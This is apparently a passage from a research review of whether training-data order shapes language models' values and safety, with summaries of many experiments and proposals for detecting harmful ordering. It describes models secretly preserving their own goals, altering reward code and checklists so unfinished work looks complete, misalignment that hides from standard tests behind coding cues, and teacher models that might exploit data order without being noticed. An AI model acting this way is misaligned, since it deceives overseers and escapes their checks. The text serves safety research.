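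Developers train chatbots to act as assistants in the last stage of training, which might suggest that order matters. The critics reply that this stage uses a special conversation format. A model may simply have learned that helpful replies follow that format, just as it has learned how code continues, and it might have learned the same thing if the conversations had come earlier. On this view, order matters mainly when examples conflict.

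These regularities are good evidence that order has little effect on behavior that the training data clearly determine. But the argument about values concerns behavior that the data don't determine, and the BERT models differed most in such cases. Proving that order has no effect in these cases is also hard, because it would require showing that two models behave alike on practically every input.

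Another reason for doubt is that enough data and regularisation may erase the effects of order. More varied data can do this by ruling out some of the competing solutions. For example, a model can't learn to flatter users instead of telling the truth if the true answer in its training data is often unwelcome.

Weight decay is less certain to help. It shrinks the direct contribution of early updates, but in the example with two valleys, the first block still determines the result after that contribution has faded, because every later gradient depended on where the first block had moved the weights. Regularisation removes this effect only if it is strong enough to eliminate one valley or make one clearly better than the other.

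### An experiment that could settle the question

The two sides disagree about what happens as training continues. The experiment on honesty and flattery proposed earlier could test their predictions if two groups of models received their examples in different orders only during the first tenth of training. The rest of training would be identical and well mixed, and the experimenter would test both groups' preferences at regular intervals.

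If early training fixes values, the groups should differ in a consistent direction after the first tenth, and the gap should last however long training continues. If later training erases the effect of order, the gap should shrink until it is no larger than the difference between random shuffles. The experimenter should also raise the learning rate again near the end, as Pawlak did, because a gap that disappears then was not permanent. Experiments that move safety data to a different stage come closest to this design.

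## What happens to safety behaviour when alignment data is moved?

Safety behaviour tends to shift towards whatever the model trained on last. In the cleanest experiment so far, swapping two training stages changed the share of harmless replies by 8 to 19 percentage points. Reported effects are much larger in other experiments that add alignment data early or late in training, but those experiments also change the amount or content of that data.

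In the unlearning experiment described above, Yu and colleagues moved refusal training between four positions without removing any examples. They measured how quickly models lost their refusal behaviour, not how often the models initially refused. The experiments in this section measure safety behaviour more directly.

### Swapping helpfulness and harmlessness

A chatbot should help its users but refuse harmful requests, and training for either aim tends to weaken the other. Developers sometimes train for them in two stages of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Swapping these stages tests the effect of order almost in isolation, because both use the same kind of objective and each starts its own learning-rate schedule from the same peak.

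In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a Llama 3 model that had already learned to follow instructions and trained it on 10,000 preference pairs about harmlessness and 10,000 about helpfulness, trying both orders, with three epochs per stage. A classifier judged whether the trained model's replies to harmful requests were safe, and a language model compared the trained model's replies to ordinary requests with those of a reference model. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives matching figures for ordinary DPO, so the two papers seem to describe the same experiment.

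| Preference training | Harmless replies | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 75.1% | 62.4% |

The model did better on each aim when training for that aim came last. Helpfulness training removed more than three quarters of the harmlessness the model had just gained. The earlier stage still had some effect, since the model that ended with harmlessness training was far more helpful, and 15 points less harmless, than the one that had only harmlessness training.

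The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Another table in Lin and colleagues' paper gives the fourth row's harmlessness score as 66.5% instead of 56.5%, which would shrink the gap between the two orders from 18.5 points to 8.5. Neither paper reports repeated runs for this comparison, so some of the difference could also be due to chance.

Both teams designed methods to reduce the conflict between the two aims. OrthAlign splits the first stage's weight changes into directions, ranks them by importance, and confines the second stage's updates to the least important ones. Huang and colleagues' method, MORA, instead changes the safety data. It combines a harmful request with a harmless one in the same prompt, for example by asking how to get a legally parked car towed and which thinking errors cognitive behavioural therapy addresses. A good reply refuses the first request and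 answers the second.

The table shows what happened when harmlessness training moved from first place to last.

| Method | Change in harmless replies | Change in helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | +18.5 points | −9.9 points |
| OrthAlign | +4.6 points | −9.3 points |
| MORA | +0.5 points | −8.9 points |

Both methods greatly reduced the effect of training order on harmlessness but left its effect on helpfulness almost unchanged. When helpfulness training came first, OrthAlign protected it no better than ordinary DPO did. The final win rate was 61.9% with OrthAlign and 62.4% with DPO. Both teams call their methods robust to training order because the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores changes by only about two to four points, but averaging hides the difference between the two.

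Mixing the two datasets is an alternative to choosing an order, but the results are inconsistent. When Huang and colleagues mixed the ordinary preference pairs, the model gave 56.2% harmless replies and had a helpfulness win rate of 71.1%, almost the same as when harmlessness training came first. In another experiment, they used a different helpfulness dataset and made each pair from the best and worst of 16 to 64 sampled replies. Mixed and sequential training then both produced more than 97% harmless replies, but the helpfulness win rate was 53–54% with mixed training and 34–46% with sequential training.

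### A null result from reordered files

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tested whether the order of examples within a single fine-tuning stage affects the model. They trained five models that can use Arabic on mixtures of ordinary requests paired with helpful replies and harmful requests paired with refusals. For three mixing ratios, they arranged the training file in four ways: helpful replies first, refusals first, the two interleaved, or all examples shuffled.

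Each model's score was its refusal rate on 1,254 harmful prompts minus its refusal rate on 10,823 harmless ones. The subtraction keeps a model from scoring well by refusing everything.

No order was consistently best. Across the 15 combinations of model and mixing ratio, helpful-first files scored highest three times and each of the other arrangements did so four times. However, the training software reshuffled the examples by default, so the models may never have seen them in the file's order. Zbib and colleagues call this a null result and draw no causal conclusion. Because of the reshuffling, the result is also no real evidence that order is unimportant.

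Some runs differed considerably. With 80% helpful examples, the model ALLaM refused 12.2% of harmless prompts after training on the refusals-first file and 23.2% after training on the randomly ordered one. Zbib and colleagues repeated one selected configuration of each model with other random seeds, and the standard deviation of this rate was at most 0.57 percentage points. Ordinary variation between shuffles may therefore be too small to explain the 11-point gap, although the repeats for ALLaM used a different mixing ratio. The researchers could not tell whether order contributed because they did not control the order in which the models actually received the examples.

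The largest gap appeared in preference training. One Llama model refused 74.8% of harmless prompts when harmful requests came first in the file, versus 29.5% when harmless requests came first and 28.3% when the two alternated. This was a single run, and all three arrangements gave about 31% with a different set of preference pairs for harmless requests. A training run can clearly go badly wrong, but this result doesn't establish that order was the cause.

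### Starting safety training during pretraining

Most safety training happens after pretraining, but developers can also put safety data into pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied when to start doing this. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote some harmful web text to explain why the behaviour it described was dangerous, and turned the most harmful text into conversations in which an assistant refuses. They also inserted a special marker at random places in harmful text, which taught the model to predict the marker when text became harmful.

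The models began training on this material at the start of pretraining, 20% or 60% of the way through, or not at all. Until then, they trained only on safe text.

Sam and colleagues then generated replies with two decoding methods. Standard decoding picked each token at random from the ten most probable. SafeBeam kept ten candidate replies and repeatedly discarded the half most likely to produce the harmfulness marker next. The best starting point depended on both the decoding method and the test.

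| Test | Best start, standard decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Against automatically optimised jailbreak text | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general knowledge before it can form a robust understanding of safety. If safety data comes too early, the model might learn shallow rules instead. SafeBeam could benefit from an earlier start because it depends on accurate predictions of the marker, and more training on the marker should improve them.

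The second explanation also points to a serious confound, because an earlier start gives the model more safety data. Interventions that start at 0% of training cover all 600 billion tokens, those that start at 20% cover 480 billion, and those that start at 60% cover 240 billion. SafeBeam may therefore work best with the earliest start because the model gets more training on the marker, rather than because the marker is introduced earlier.

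Sam and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that timing matters because more safety data did not always make the models safer. That doesn't follow, because a moderate amount of safety data could work best whenever it appears in training. The starting point also changes how much harmful material the model learns about. Models trained only on safe text were the least safe under standard decoding, perhaps because they had learned too little about harmful requests to recognise them.

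The experiment would come much closer to isolating order if every model received the same 240 billion tokens of treated text and the same safe text, with the treated text placed at the beginning, middle or end of training. It would also need repeated pretraining runs, because the error bars reported for the attack tests with standard decoding measure variation between repeated samples from a model, which may be much smaller than the variation between models.

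### Early alignment documents

What a model learns from alignment data in pretraining can persist through later training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of general text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, about 1% of the data in both phases consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems that behaved well in high-stakes situations.

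The test described situations where an AI system had to choose between two actions. In one, the system is designing its successor and can either make the new system follow its developers' specification or secretly preserve its own goals. Before post-training, models without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and models with them did so 9% of the time. On a separate set of questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

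All the models then went through the same post-training, which included 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. Early data therefore had a large effect that survived post-training. But the experiment added documents rather than moving them, so it does not show that they worked better because they came early.

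Tice and colleagues report that adding the alignment documents only during midtraining, the last tenth of base training, produced most of the benefit. This suggests that developers could add them to an existing pretrained model instead of including them from the start. To test order alone, the version with early documents and the midtraining-only version would have to use the same documents equally often.

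Early exposure to documents about misaligned AI systems raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% before post-training. After post-training, however, that model chose misaligned actions less often than the model without any added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target. They also found that other ways of adding such documents caused a lasting increase in misalignment, so early exposure to bad examples does not reliably protect against it.

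Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, provide further evidence that safety training can survive later stages. They asked each base model to write structured documents about harmful and ordinary requests. The documents set out what the user wanted, the relevant facts and the possible consequences of an answer. The model also wrote its reasoning and an answer, and another model filtered the results. The researchers then trained the base model on about 200 million tokens of this material.

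| Model | Successful attacks, before | Successful attacks, after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 4.9% |

The models largely kept this improvement after fine-tuning on general data without any safety examples, and kept much of it after reinforcement learning that did not reward safety. They were safer than models that received safety training only after midtraining, but that result alone does not separate the effect of position from that of the particular data Zhao and colleagues used. To separate the two, they would need to train another model on the same material after the general fine-tuning.

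### A few late examples against a large early dataset

Early alignment data is more fragile when later examples contradict it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, using a fictional shipping business where a model chooses which crew to send on a trading run. The model could try to maximise profit or follow a charter with seven rules, and the two motives sometimes favoured different crews.

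The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with roughly 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, mixed with an equal amount of general text. After ordinary instruction tuning, they trained it on 8,192 examples in which the profitable choice was also the one the charter required. The model could learn the task from these examples, but not which motive it should have.

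After midtraining and fine-tuning, the model followed the charter 90% of the time when the two motives conflicted. A second model, midtrained on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit, chose profit 92% of the time after the same fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that earlier data can determine which motive a model follows when later data fits both.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 late examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite motive.

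| Midtraining | Late examples | Choices that matched the midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

Baines and colleagues give the size of the conflicting data as 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another. By either count, the midtraining documents contained more than 2,000 times as many tokens. Changing the mixture of late examples also affected behaviour more than large changes in the amount of midtraining did, and the same was true of two smaller Gemma models.

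The two charter-trained models could look alike in conversation. Both could recall the charter's rules, and they said about equally often that they preferred following rules to making a profit. In the actual task, however, the model trained with the conflicting examples had become much more sensitive to price, abandoning the charter more often as the approved crew became more expensive. The model trained with only ambiguous examples continued to follow the rules. A test that only asked the models about their values would have missed this change.

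The experiment shows how much influence a few late examples can have, but it does not test order alone. The runs differ in their data, because 164 ambiguous examples became conflicting ones. The early and late material also differed in form. Most of the fine-tuning examples looked like the final test. The midtraining documents did not use a chat format, though many described dispatchers following the charter.

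The 2% figure also understates the strength of the conflicting data. The other 98% of the fine-tuning examples fitted both motives equally well, so only the 164 replacements distinguished between them, and all 164 favoured the motive opposed to the midtraining. To isolate the effect of order, the researchers could put the same 164 examples before the charter documents in one run and after them in another. They would have to keep the learning rate and the method of updating the weights the same at both positions.

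In another experiment, Baines and colleagues tested whether early training could teach rules that later examples never demonstrated. They included all seven charter rules in midtraining but only five in fine-tuning. With this midtraining, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had received unrelated midtraining. For the larger Gemma model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The benefit was smaller still when the midtraining documents described these two rules but did not show anyone following them.

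These results need not conflict with the more favourable ones from Tice, Zhao and their colleagues. Zhao's team later trained its models on data mostly unrelated to safety, and Tice's team used later training that also favoured safe behaviour. Baines and colleagues instead trained directly against the early motive. The effect of early alignment data may therefore survive neutral or supportive training, but be lost when even a small amount of later training contradicts it.

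### Harmful data before, after or mixed with good data

Fine-tuning a chatbot on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave dangerous medical advice and praised Nazis, although its fine-tuning data contained nothing of the kind. GPT-4o had already been through safety training, so this is another case of a relatively small amount of late data overriding earlier training.

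In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) either mixed insecure code with helpful conversations during training, or trained models on the insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. Both arrangements could make the models look safe on standard questions even though they were still misaligned.

After training on mixed data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions, and GPT-4.1 to less than 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The rates were much higher when the researchers told the models to format each answer as Python text, which resembled the insecure-code training.

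| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, with coding cue | GPT-4.1, with coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Training on good conversations last did not solve the problem either. Even after 10,000 good examples, models could pass the standard tests but still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained a coding cue. The models seem to have learned from the later data to behave well in ordinary conversation without losing what they had learned in a coding context.

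The cue can also be an ordinary topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Anyone comparing orders of good and bad data therefore needs to test the models in contexts that resemble the bad data, because a standard test could make two very different models look equally safe.

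*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports other experiments, on harmful financial, medical and sports advice, which suggest that mixing in good data does not always hide misalignment so well.

In that 2025 work, adding unrelated conversations slightly reduced the misalignment in some cases but did not remove it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, spread good examples evenly through harmful fine-tuning data. Randomly chosen examples had a mediocre effect. Examples that an aligned model predicted much better than misaligned models did were more effective. The experiment varied the amount and choice of good data, but not its position.

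A clean test of order would use fixed numbers of insecure-code examples and good conversations in three arrangements: code first, conversations first, and both mixed. Dubiński and colleagues tried code first and mixed, but not conversations first. The original experiment on emergent misalignment did not test that arrangement either, because it used no matching set of good conversations.

### Order in reinforcement learning

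The effect of order is harder to isolate in reinforcement learning because changing the order of the tasks also changes the data that the models collect, as with Turner's imagined robots.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on a sequence of tasks, trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour. The first rewarded flattering users about their political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward, which they had not trained it to change.

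The model that completed the whole curriculum altered its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model not to flatter users made tampering less common but did not eliminate it. These results suggest that mild misbehaviour can generalise to more serious misbehaviour. They do not show that the gradual order was necessary, because the comparison models trained in fewer environments, not in the same ones in a different order. Running the curriculum backwards or shuffling its environments would test that.

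More recent work shows that the effect of early alignment data can depend on whether reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on examples follows it. Baines and colleagues added the weight changes from charter midtraining to a finished Gemma chatbot, then trained it on ambiguous shipping tasks. After fine-tuning on examples, the model followed the charter about 34 points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only about 8 points, and both models chose profit slightly more often than they followed the charter.

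When the researchers let the model reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter, used its rules to narrow down the options, and then chose the most profitable crew anyway. The model had retained the early material, but that material no longer determined its choice. Finding the cheapest crew may have been an easier way to earn the reward than checking several rules.

Safety midtraining held up better in Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, even without a reward for safety. The two studies used different models, data and tasks, so they do not show which kinds of early training will last.

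### How well each experiment isolates order

The table starts with the experiment that comes closest to changing only the order.

| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Outcome and effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Order of harmlessness and helpfulness stages | Examples, number of epochs, type of objective | With harmlessness last, harmless replies rose by 18.5 points (or 8.5) and helpfulness fell by 9.9 |
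| Zbib and colleagues | Order of examples in the training file | Models and mixing ratios within each comparison | No consistent effect, but the software reshuffled the examples |
| Sam and colleagues | Start of safety data, and therefore its amount | Model size and total pretraining tokens | Best start ranged from 0% to 60%, depending on the test and decoding method |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Good data mixed with insecure code or placed after it | Sources of good and bad data | Misalignment remained under coding cues, at 22–43% for mixtures with 20% or 90% insecure code |
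| Baines and colleagues | Content of 164 of 8,192 late examples | Midtraining and number of late examples | Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% |
| Tice and colleagues | Presence of alignment documents in base training | Post-training | Misaligned choices after post-training fell from 34% to 9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Addition of safety midtraining | Base models | Successful attacks fell from 25–34% to 5–8%, and much of the gain survived later training |
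| Denison and colleagues | Number of environments that rewarded misbehaviour | Final test of reward tampering | 45 of 32,768 trials after the full curriculum, compared with 0 of 100,000 for a helpful-only model |

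## Can a careless or automated pipeline do this without an attacker?

Training pipelines sometimes put data in a harmful order by accident. Developers have reported lower accuracy, noisy training and, in one large run, a lasting shift in the training loss. No such accident is known to have changed a model's values, but the developers measured loss and accuracy, not preferences. Automated systems that choose training data might also come to exploit order without anyone intending it, though no one has demonstrated this yet.

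### Shuffle buffers that are too small

A full shuffle is slow when a dataset doesn't fit in memory, because the program has to fetch each example from a different place on the disk. *scDataset* (D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano, 2025) estimates that a single pass over data from 100 million cells would take more than 58 days this way. Many programs instead read the file from start to finish and mix the examples in a shuffle buffer. The program fills the buffer, then repeatedly picks a random example from it for training and replaces it with the next one from the file.

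Suppose a file contains a million examples and the last 100,000 all come from a legal archive. The table shows how much of the training data is legal text at each point.

| Training examples | Full shuffle | Buffer of 10,000 | Buffer of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 800,000 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Next 90,000 | 10% | 0% | 34% |
| Next 10,000 | 10% | 37% | 61% |
| Last 100,000 | 10% | 96% | 63% |

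With the smaller buffer, the model trains on no legal text for most of the run, then almost entirely on legal text at the end. Even with a buffer ten times larger, the first 800,000 examples contain no legal text.

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent without Full Data Shuffle*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2022) shuffled data sorted by label, using a buffer that held 10% of the dataset. The resulting models were more accurate than those trained without shuffling but less accurate than those trained with a full shuffle. Sorted data is common because databases often store records by date or some other feature. In D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano's cell data, about 7 million cells from the same experimental plate are stored in a row, so a buffer of 10,000 cells nearly always contains cells from only one plate.

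In *Same model, better performance*, Greco and Rawlik (2025) measured the effect in BEND, a benchmark for models of DNA. One of its tasks trains a small classifier on 959,039 DNA sequences, which are stored in genome order and read through a buffer of only 200. Neighbouring sequences often overlap, so the batches contained many near-copies. They compared this with shuffling the data before storing it. The scores below run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

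| Model | Original order with small buffer | Shuffled before storage |
|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 0.868 | 0.900 |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.893 | 0.910 |
| ResNet-LM | 0.890 | 0.919 |

The fault changed which model ranked first. It also made results depend on hardware, since reading the files with 15 parallel workers instead of one raised HyenaDNA's score to 0.878. After proper shuffling, the number of workers made almost no difference.

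### Long documents and weak shuffling formulas

A program can shuffle documents well and still produce unbalanced batches. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes this fault in the training of SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The team replaced a data loader that was slowing training, and the loss became noisier. The new loader took consecutive pieces from each document, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a batch. The team fixed this by shuffling the pieces in advance, which took about an hour. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same hazard and a similar remedy.

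*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a harmless accident. The developers sorted their data by hash, a random-looking number calculated from each sample's content. This works like a shuffle, except that identical samples have the same hash and end up together. Duplicates landed at about the same place in each of the 16 files for a training phase, so the loss dipped briefly 16 times per phase. The developers found no measurable effect on training and left the duplicates in.

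The best-documented fault in a large run comes from Marin, an open project that trained a language model with 32 billion parameters. To avoid storing a huge shuffled list, its software calculated which example came at each position x:

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

N is the number of examples, and a and b are fixed numbers. If a and N have no common factor, every example comes up exactly once, but the order can still be far from random. With a million examples, a = 7 and b = 0, the program takes examples 0, 7, 14 and so on, sweeping through the file seven times. If the last 100,000 examples are legal text, each sweep ends with about 14,300 legal examples in a row.

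Near step 190,000 of 192,000, Marin's training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, although the developers had not changed the data mixture. The loss on validation text stayed stable, which suggested that the incoming data had changed rather than the model. The learning rate had fallen most of the way by then, so unusual batches could barely change the weights. Marin's software drew from each source in fixed proportions, which limited the problem to the order within each source.

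The developers went back to step 160,000 and switched to a Feistel permutation, which splits the binary digits of each position into two halves and scrambles them over several rounds. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) credits this change with completely fixing the shift in loss. The average benchmark score also rose from 63.0 to 65.2, but the second attempt used different mathematics data and extra Python code, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the shuffle.

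### Restarts, seeds and sorting for speed

Large training runs stop and restart many times, and each restart can disturb the order. In *No Second Run* (2026), AI agents debugging a large pretraining run found that the software lost the original data order when training resumed with a different number of parallel workers. This kind of fault can also change how often each example is used. Suppose training stops halfway through a million examples, and the program then draws a new random order and skips to the midpoint of that order. About 250,000 examples will be used twice, and another 250,000 will never be used. If the program instead resets its random seed and doesn't restore its place in the data, it can repeat the opening batches.

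Seed faults can be hard to notice. In SmolLM3, a repeated seed affected the starting weights rather than the data order, making the weights in different parts of the model related. The loss curve looked normal. Hugging Face discovered the fault only because the model scored worse than a smaller predecessor, and restarted training after a trillion tokens.

The order can also vary without anyone changing a setting. In *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026), parallel workers delivered batches as they finished them, and accuracy differed by about 0.5% between supposedly identical runs, which was enough to hide real improvements to the model. Fixing the order, together with other measures to stabilise training, reduced the difference to about 0.13%.

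Engineers sometimes choose a non-random order for convenience. They may join several sources end to end, though Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) advises drawing every batch from a fixed mixture instead. They may also sort examples by length to reduce padding, but in Dini and colleagues' Italian experiments this changed how models represented length. Such sorting might matter more in safety training, because refusals are often shorter than helpful answers and many of them could end up at one end of the dataset. Nobody seems to have reported this happening.

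### Loss spikes

Even in well-shuffled data, a particular batch can disrupt training if it arrives at the wrong moment. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022, had about 20 loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that the developers returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The spikes did not recur when they replayed the same batches from a different checkpoint, so the batches alone were not the cause.

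*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the training of OLMo 2, another language model. Text with long repeated sequences often accompanied spikes, but the same text could cause a spike in one data order and not in another. Removing such text made spikes rarer but did not eliminate them.

Other evidence suggests that the order often affects when an unstable model's loss spikes rather than whether it does. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping high-loss batches only delayed the spikes. Marin also had severe spikes, which stopped after the developers changed the model's architecture.

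A spike can seriously damage a model if it lasts, but developers often undo the damage. In *K2-Horizon*, 69% of the spike episodes in the largest model's first training phase occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a program that responds to a spike automatically by skipping the update and putting the data back at a random later point. This changes the order of the data in response to the model's behaviour, but the program follows a fixed rule that isn't designed to favour one order over another.

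### Teacher models that learn to exploit order

LeDoux argues that a system could learn to exploit order without an attacker if its training rewards the results. Suppose a teacher model writes or selects data for a student model and is rewarded for the student's progress. If some orders help the student learn faster, training will favour teachers that produce them, even if nobody understands why those orders work. The order could also affect which solution the student learns, as the stride did in the arithmetic networks. Developers would have little reason to investigate, because every example would be genuine and the student would be performing well. If students later become teachers, LeDoux expects the effect to grow over successive generations.

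The argument depends on three conditions:

1. The teacher influences the order of the student's data.
2. Training rewards the teacher for the student's results.
3. Nobody monitors the patterns that order creates across training steps.

LeDoux considers it likely that some production systems already meet all three, but names none.

Teacher models influence the order of training examples in some systems. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) sorts a student's problems from easy to hard by their pass rate, using records from the teacher's own training. But people chose that sorting rule, and the teacher could not change it. Training software also commonly shuffles examples after a teacher has generated or curated them, as it did in the Arabic safety experiments of Zbib and colleagues. LeDoux therefore goes too far in claiming that any such teacher controls at least the order of its data.

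Researchers also reward teachers for helping students. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models that write explanations for students to learn from. *Sherpa* (2026) trains a tutor according to how much its student improves. Both teachers help through the content of what they write. The student in *Sherpa* improves by using the tutoring conversation in its input while its weights stay fixed, so the interaction between successive gradients that LeDoux describes cannot occur.

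GraB and the scheduling methods based on commutators come closer to meeting the first two conditions together, since they choose an order to improve training, but they use explicit rules that people can inspect. AI agents that maintain training pipelines might affect the order less visibly. The agents in *No Second Run* diagnose faults, including in data loading, and later runs keep the improvements. If developers kept any change that raised a model's scores, they could also keep an order with unnoticed side effects, even if they hadn't trained the agents to teach.

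The third condition is the easiest to meet. Developers watch the loss from step to step, which is how the SmolLM3 and Marin teams noticed faults in their training runs. But they are looking for disruption, and an order that speeds up learning would make the loss curves look better. LeDoux's measurement of the "ordering" share of the gradient would not reveal such an order either, because that share was similar for successful and unsuccessful orders.

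Even if a system met all three conditions, there would have to be an order worth finding. LeDoux reasons that if an arbitrary fixed shuffle could make the arithmetic networks succeed, an optimised teacher should find orders at least as good. But LeDoux also explains that almost any repeated order suits this kind of arithmetic, so the conclusion doesn't follow for other tasks. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), language models did worse when the data kept the same arrangement in every epoch than when it was reshuffled. They did best when the program also cut the documents into new sequences each time.

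The teacher would probably also have easier ways to earn its reward. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, the order of the problems mattered little compared with the choice of answers, so a teacher that controlled both would probably first learn to choose better answers. Dai and colleagues' gains from sorting web pages suggest that a teacher could earn some reward by changing the order, but small gains are hard to learn from when scores also vary between shuffles.

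An order that improves test scores may also favour particular values, either by accident or because the test rewards a trait such as flattery. Nobody has shown a teacher that learns to exploit order in either way. To look for one, an experimenter could give a teacher a fixed set of examples, let it choose only their order, and reward it for the student's score. The experimenter could then test the students for preferences that played no part in the reward, and compare them with students trained on many random shuffles.

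## How can harmful ordering be detected and prevented?

The most reliable protection against harmful ordering is to have an independent process shuffle the data and to keep a record that others can check. Detecting a harmful order afterwards is much harder. Inspecting the training examples doesn't help, because all of them are genuine and each appears as often as it should.

### Checking the sequence as well as the examples

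An auditor with a log of each batch's contents can test whether the sequence looks random. This test catches crude attacks immediately. If a dataset has ten equally common classes, fewer than one in 10³⁰ random batches of 32 examples will contain only one class, so a single such batch shows that the data was not shuffled properly. The test would also reveal a shuffle buffer that is too small.

However, the auditor will only find patterns they look for. In the stride order from LeDoux's arithmetic experiment, a pair's position depends on its first number and is unrelated to its answer, so a test for sorting by answer would find nothing. The fixed random order looks random within each epoch, so the auditor would have to compare epochs to notice that it repeats.

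The log must also record what the model actually received. Shumailov and colleagues' attack code sits between the data loader and the trainer, so a log written by the loader would show the harmless order. The program should therefore record each batch when it computes the gradient.

### Signals during training

A developer can also look for the effects of order on the model by rerunning part of training from a checkpoint with fresh shuffles. LeDoux used such reruns to measure the gradient's "ordering" share, but that measurement can't distinguish helpful orders from harmful ones.

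Comparing the resulting models' behaviour would be more informative. Suppose the developer scores each model on flattery. If the original order was another random shuffle, the original model is no more likely than any rerun to have the highest score. With three reruns, the original would score highest by chance one time in four. Reducing this to one in 20 takes 19 reruns, so checking 1% of training this way would add about 19% to the total training compute.

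LeDoux suggests four signals that might be cheaper to monitor:

- the correlation between successive batch gradients
- how much Adam enlarges the updates, compared with plain gradient steps
- how evenly Adam distributes the effective learning rate across the weights
- the curvature of the loss along a chosen direction

Some training measurements differed clearly between orders. Effective learning rates varied less across weights in the two successful fixed orders than in the reshuffled run, with coefficients of variation of 5.7 and 6.6 compared with 10.6. When LeDoux sorted the data by answer, the average gradients of consecutive epochs pointed in broadly opposite directions about 70% of the time.

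These numbers come from one run per order on a toy task, and nobody knows how often the signals would raise a false alarm. Even a low rate could make them useless, since a monitor that wrongly flags one step in 1,000 would raise 200 false alarms over 200,000 steps. Pretraining that passes over its data only once also has no epochs to compare. LeDoux adds that detecting a consistent push among the large background of order effects may require knowing which directions in weight space to watch, and therefore which behaviour to worry about.

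### Finding a known order in a finished model

A finished language model retains a faint trace of the order of its training examples, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, showed. A palimpsest is a manuscript in which erased writing remains faintly visible beneath newer text. They use the trace to test whether someone has built a product on another developer's model:

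1. Take a random sample of the original model's training examples and note when the model received each one.
2. Measure how probable the suspect model considers each example.
3. Adjust for how predictable the text is in general, using an unrelated reference model.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the adjusted probabilities and the training order.

If the suspect model descends from the original, it should tend to favour the later examples. If the two are unrelated and the original developer shuffled the data, any correlation with the training order is due to chance. For n examples, chance correlations have a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). With 10,001 examples that is 0.01, so a correlation of 0.05 is five standard deviations above zero. An unrelated model would produce a value that high only about once in 3.5 million tests.

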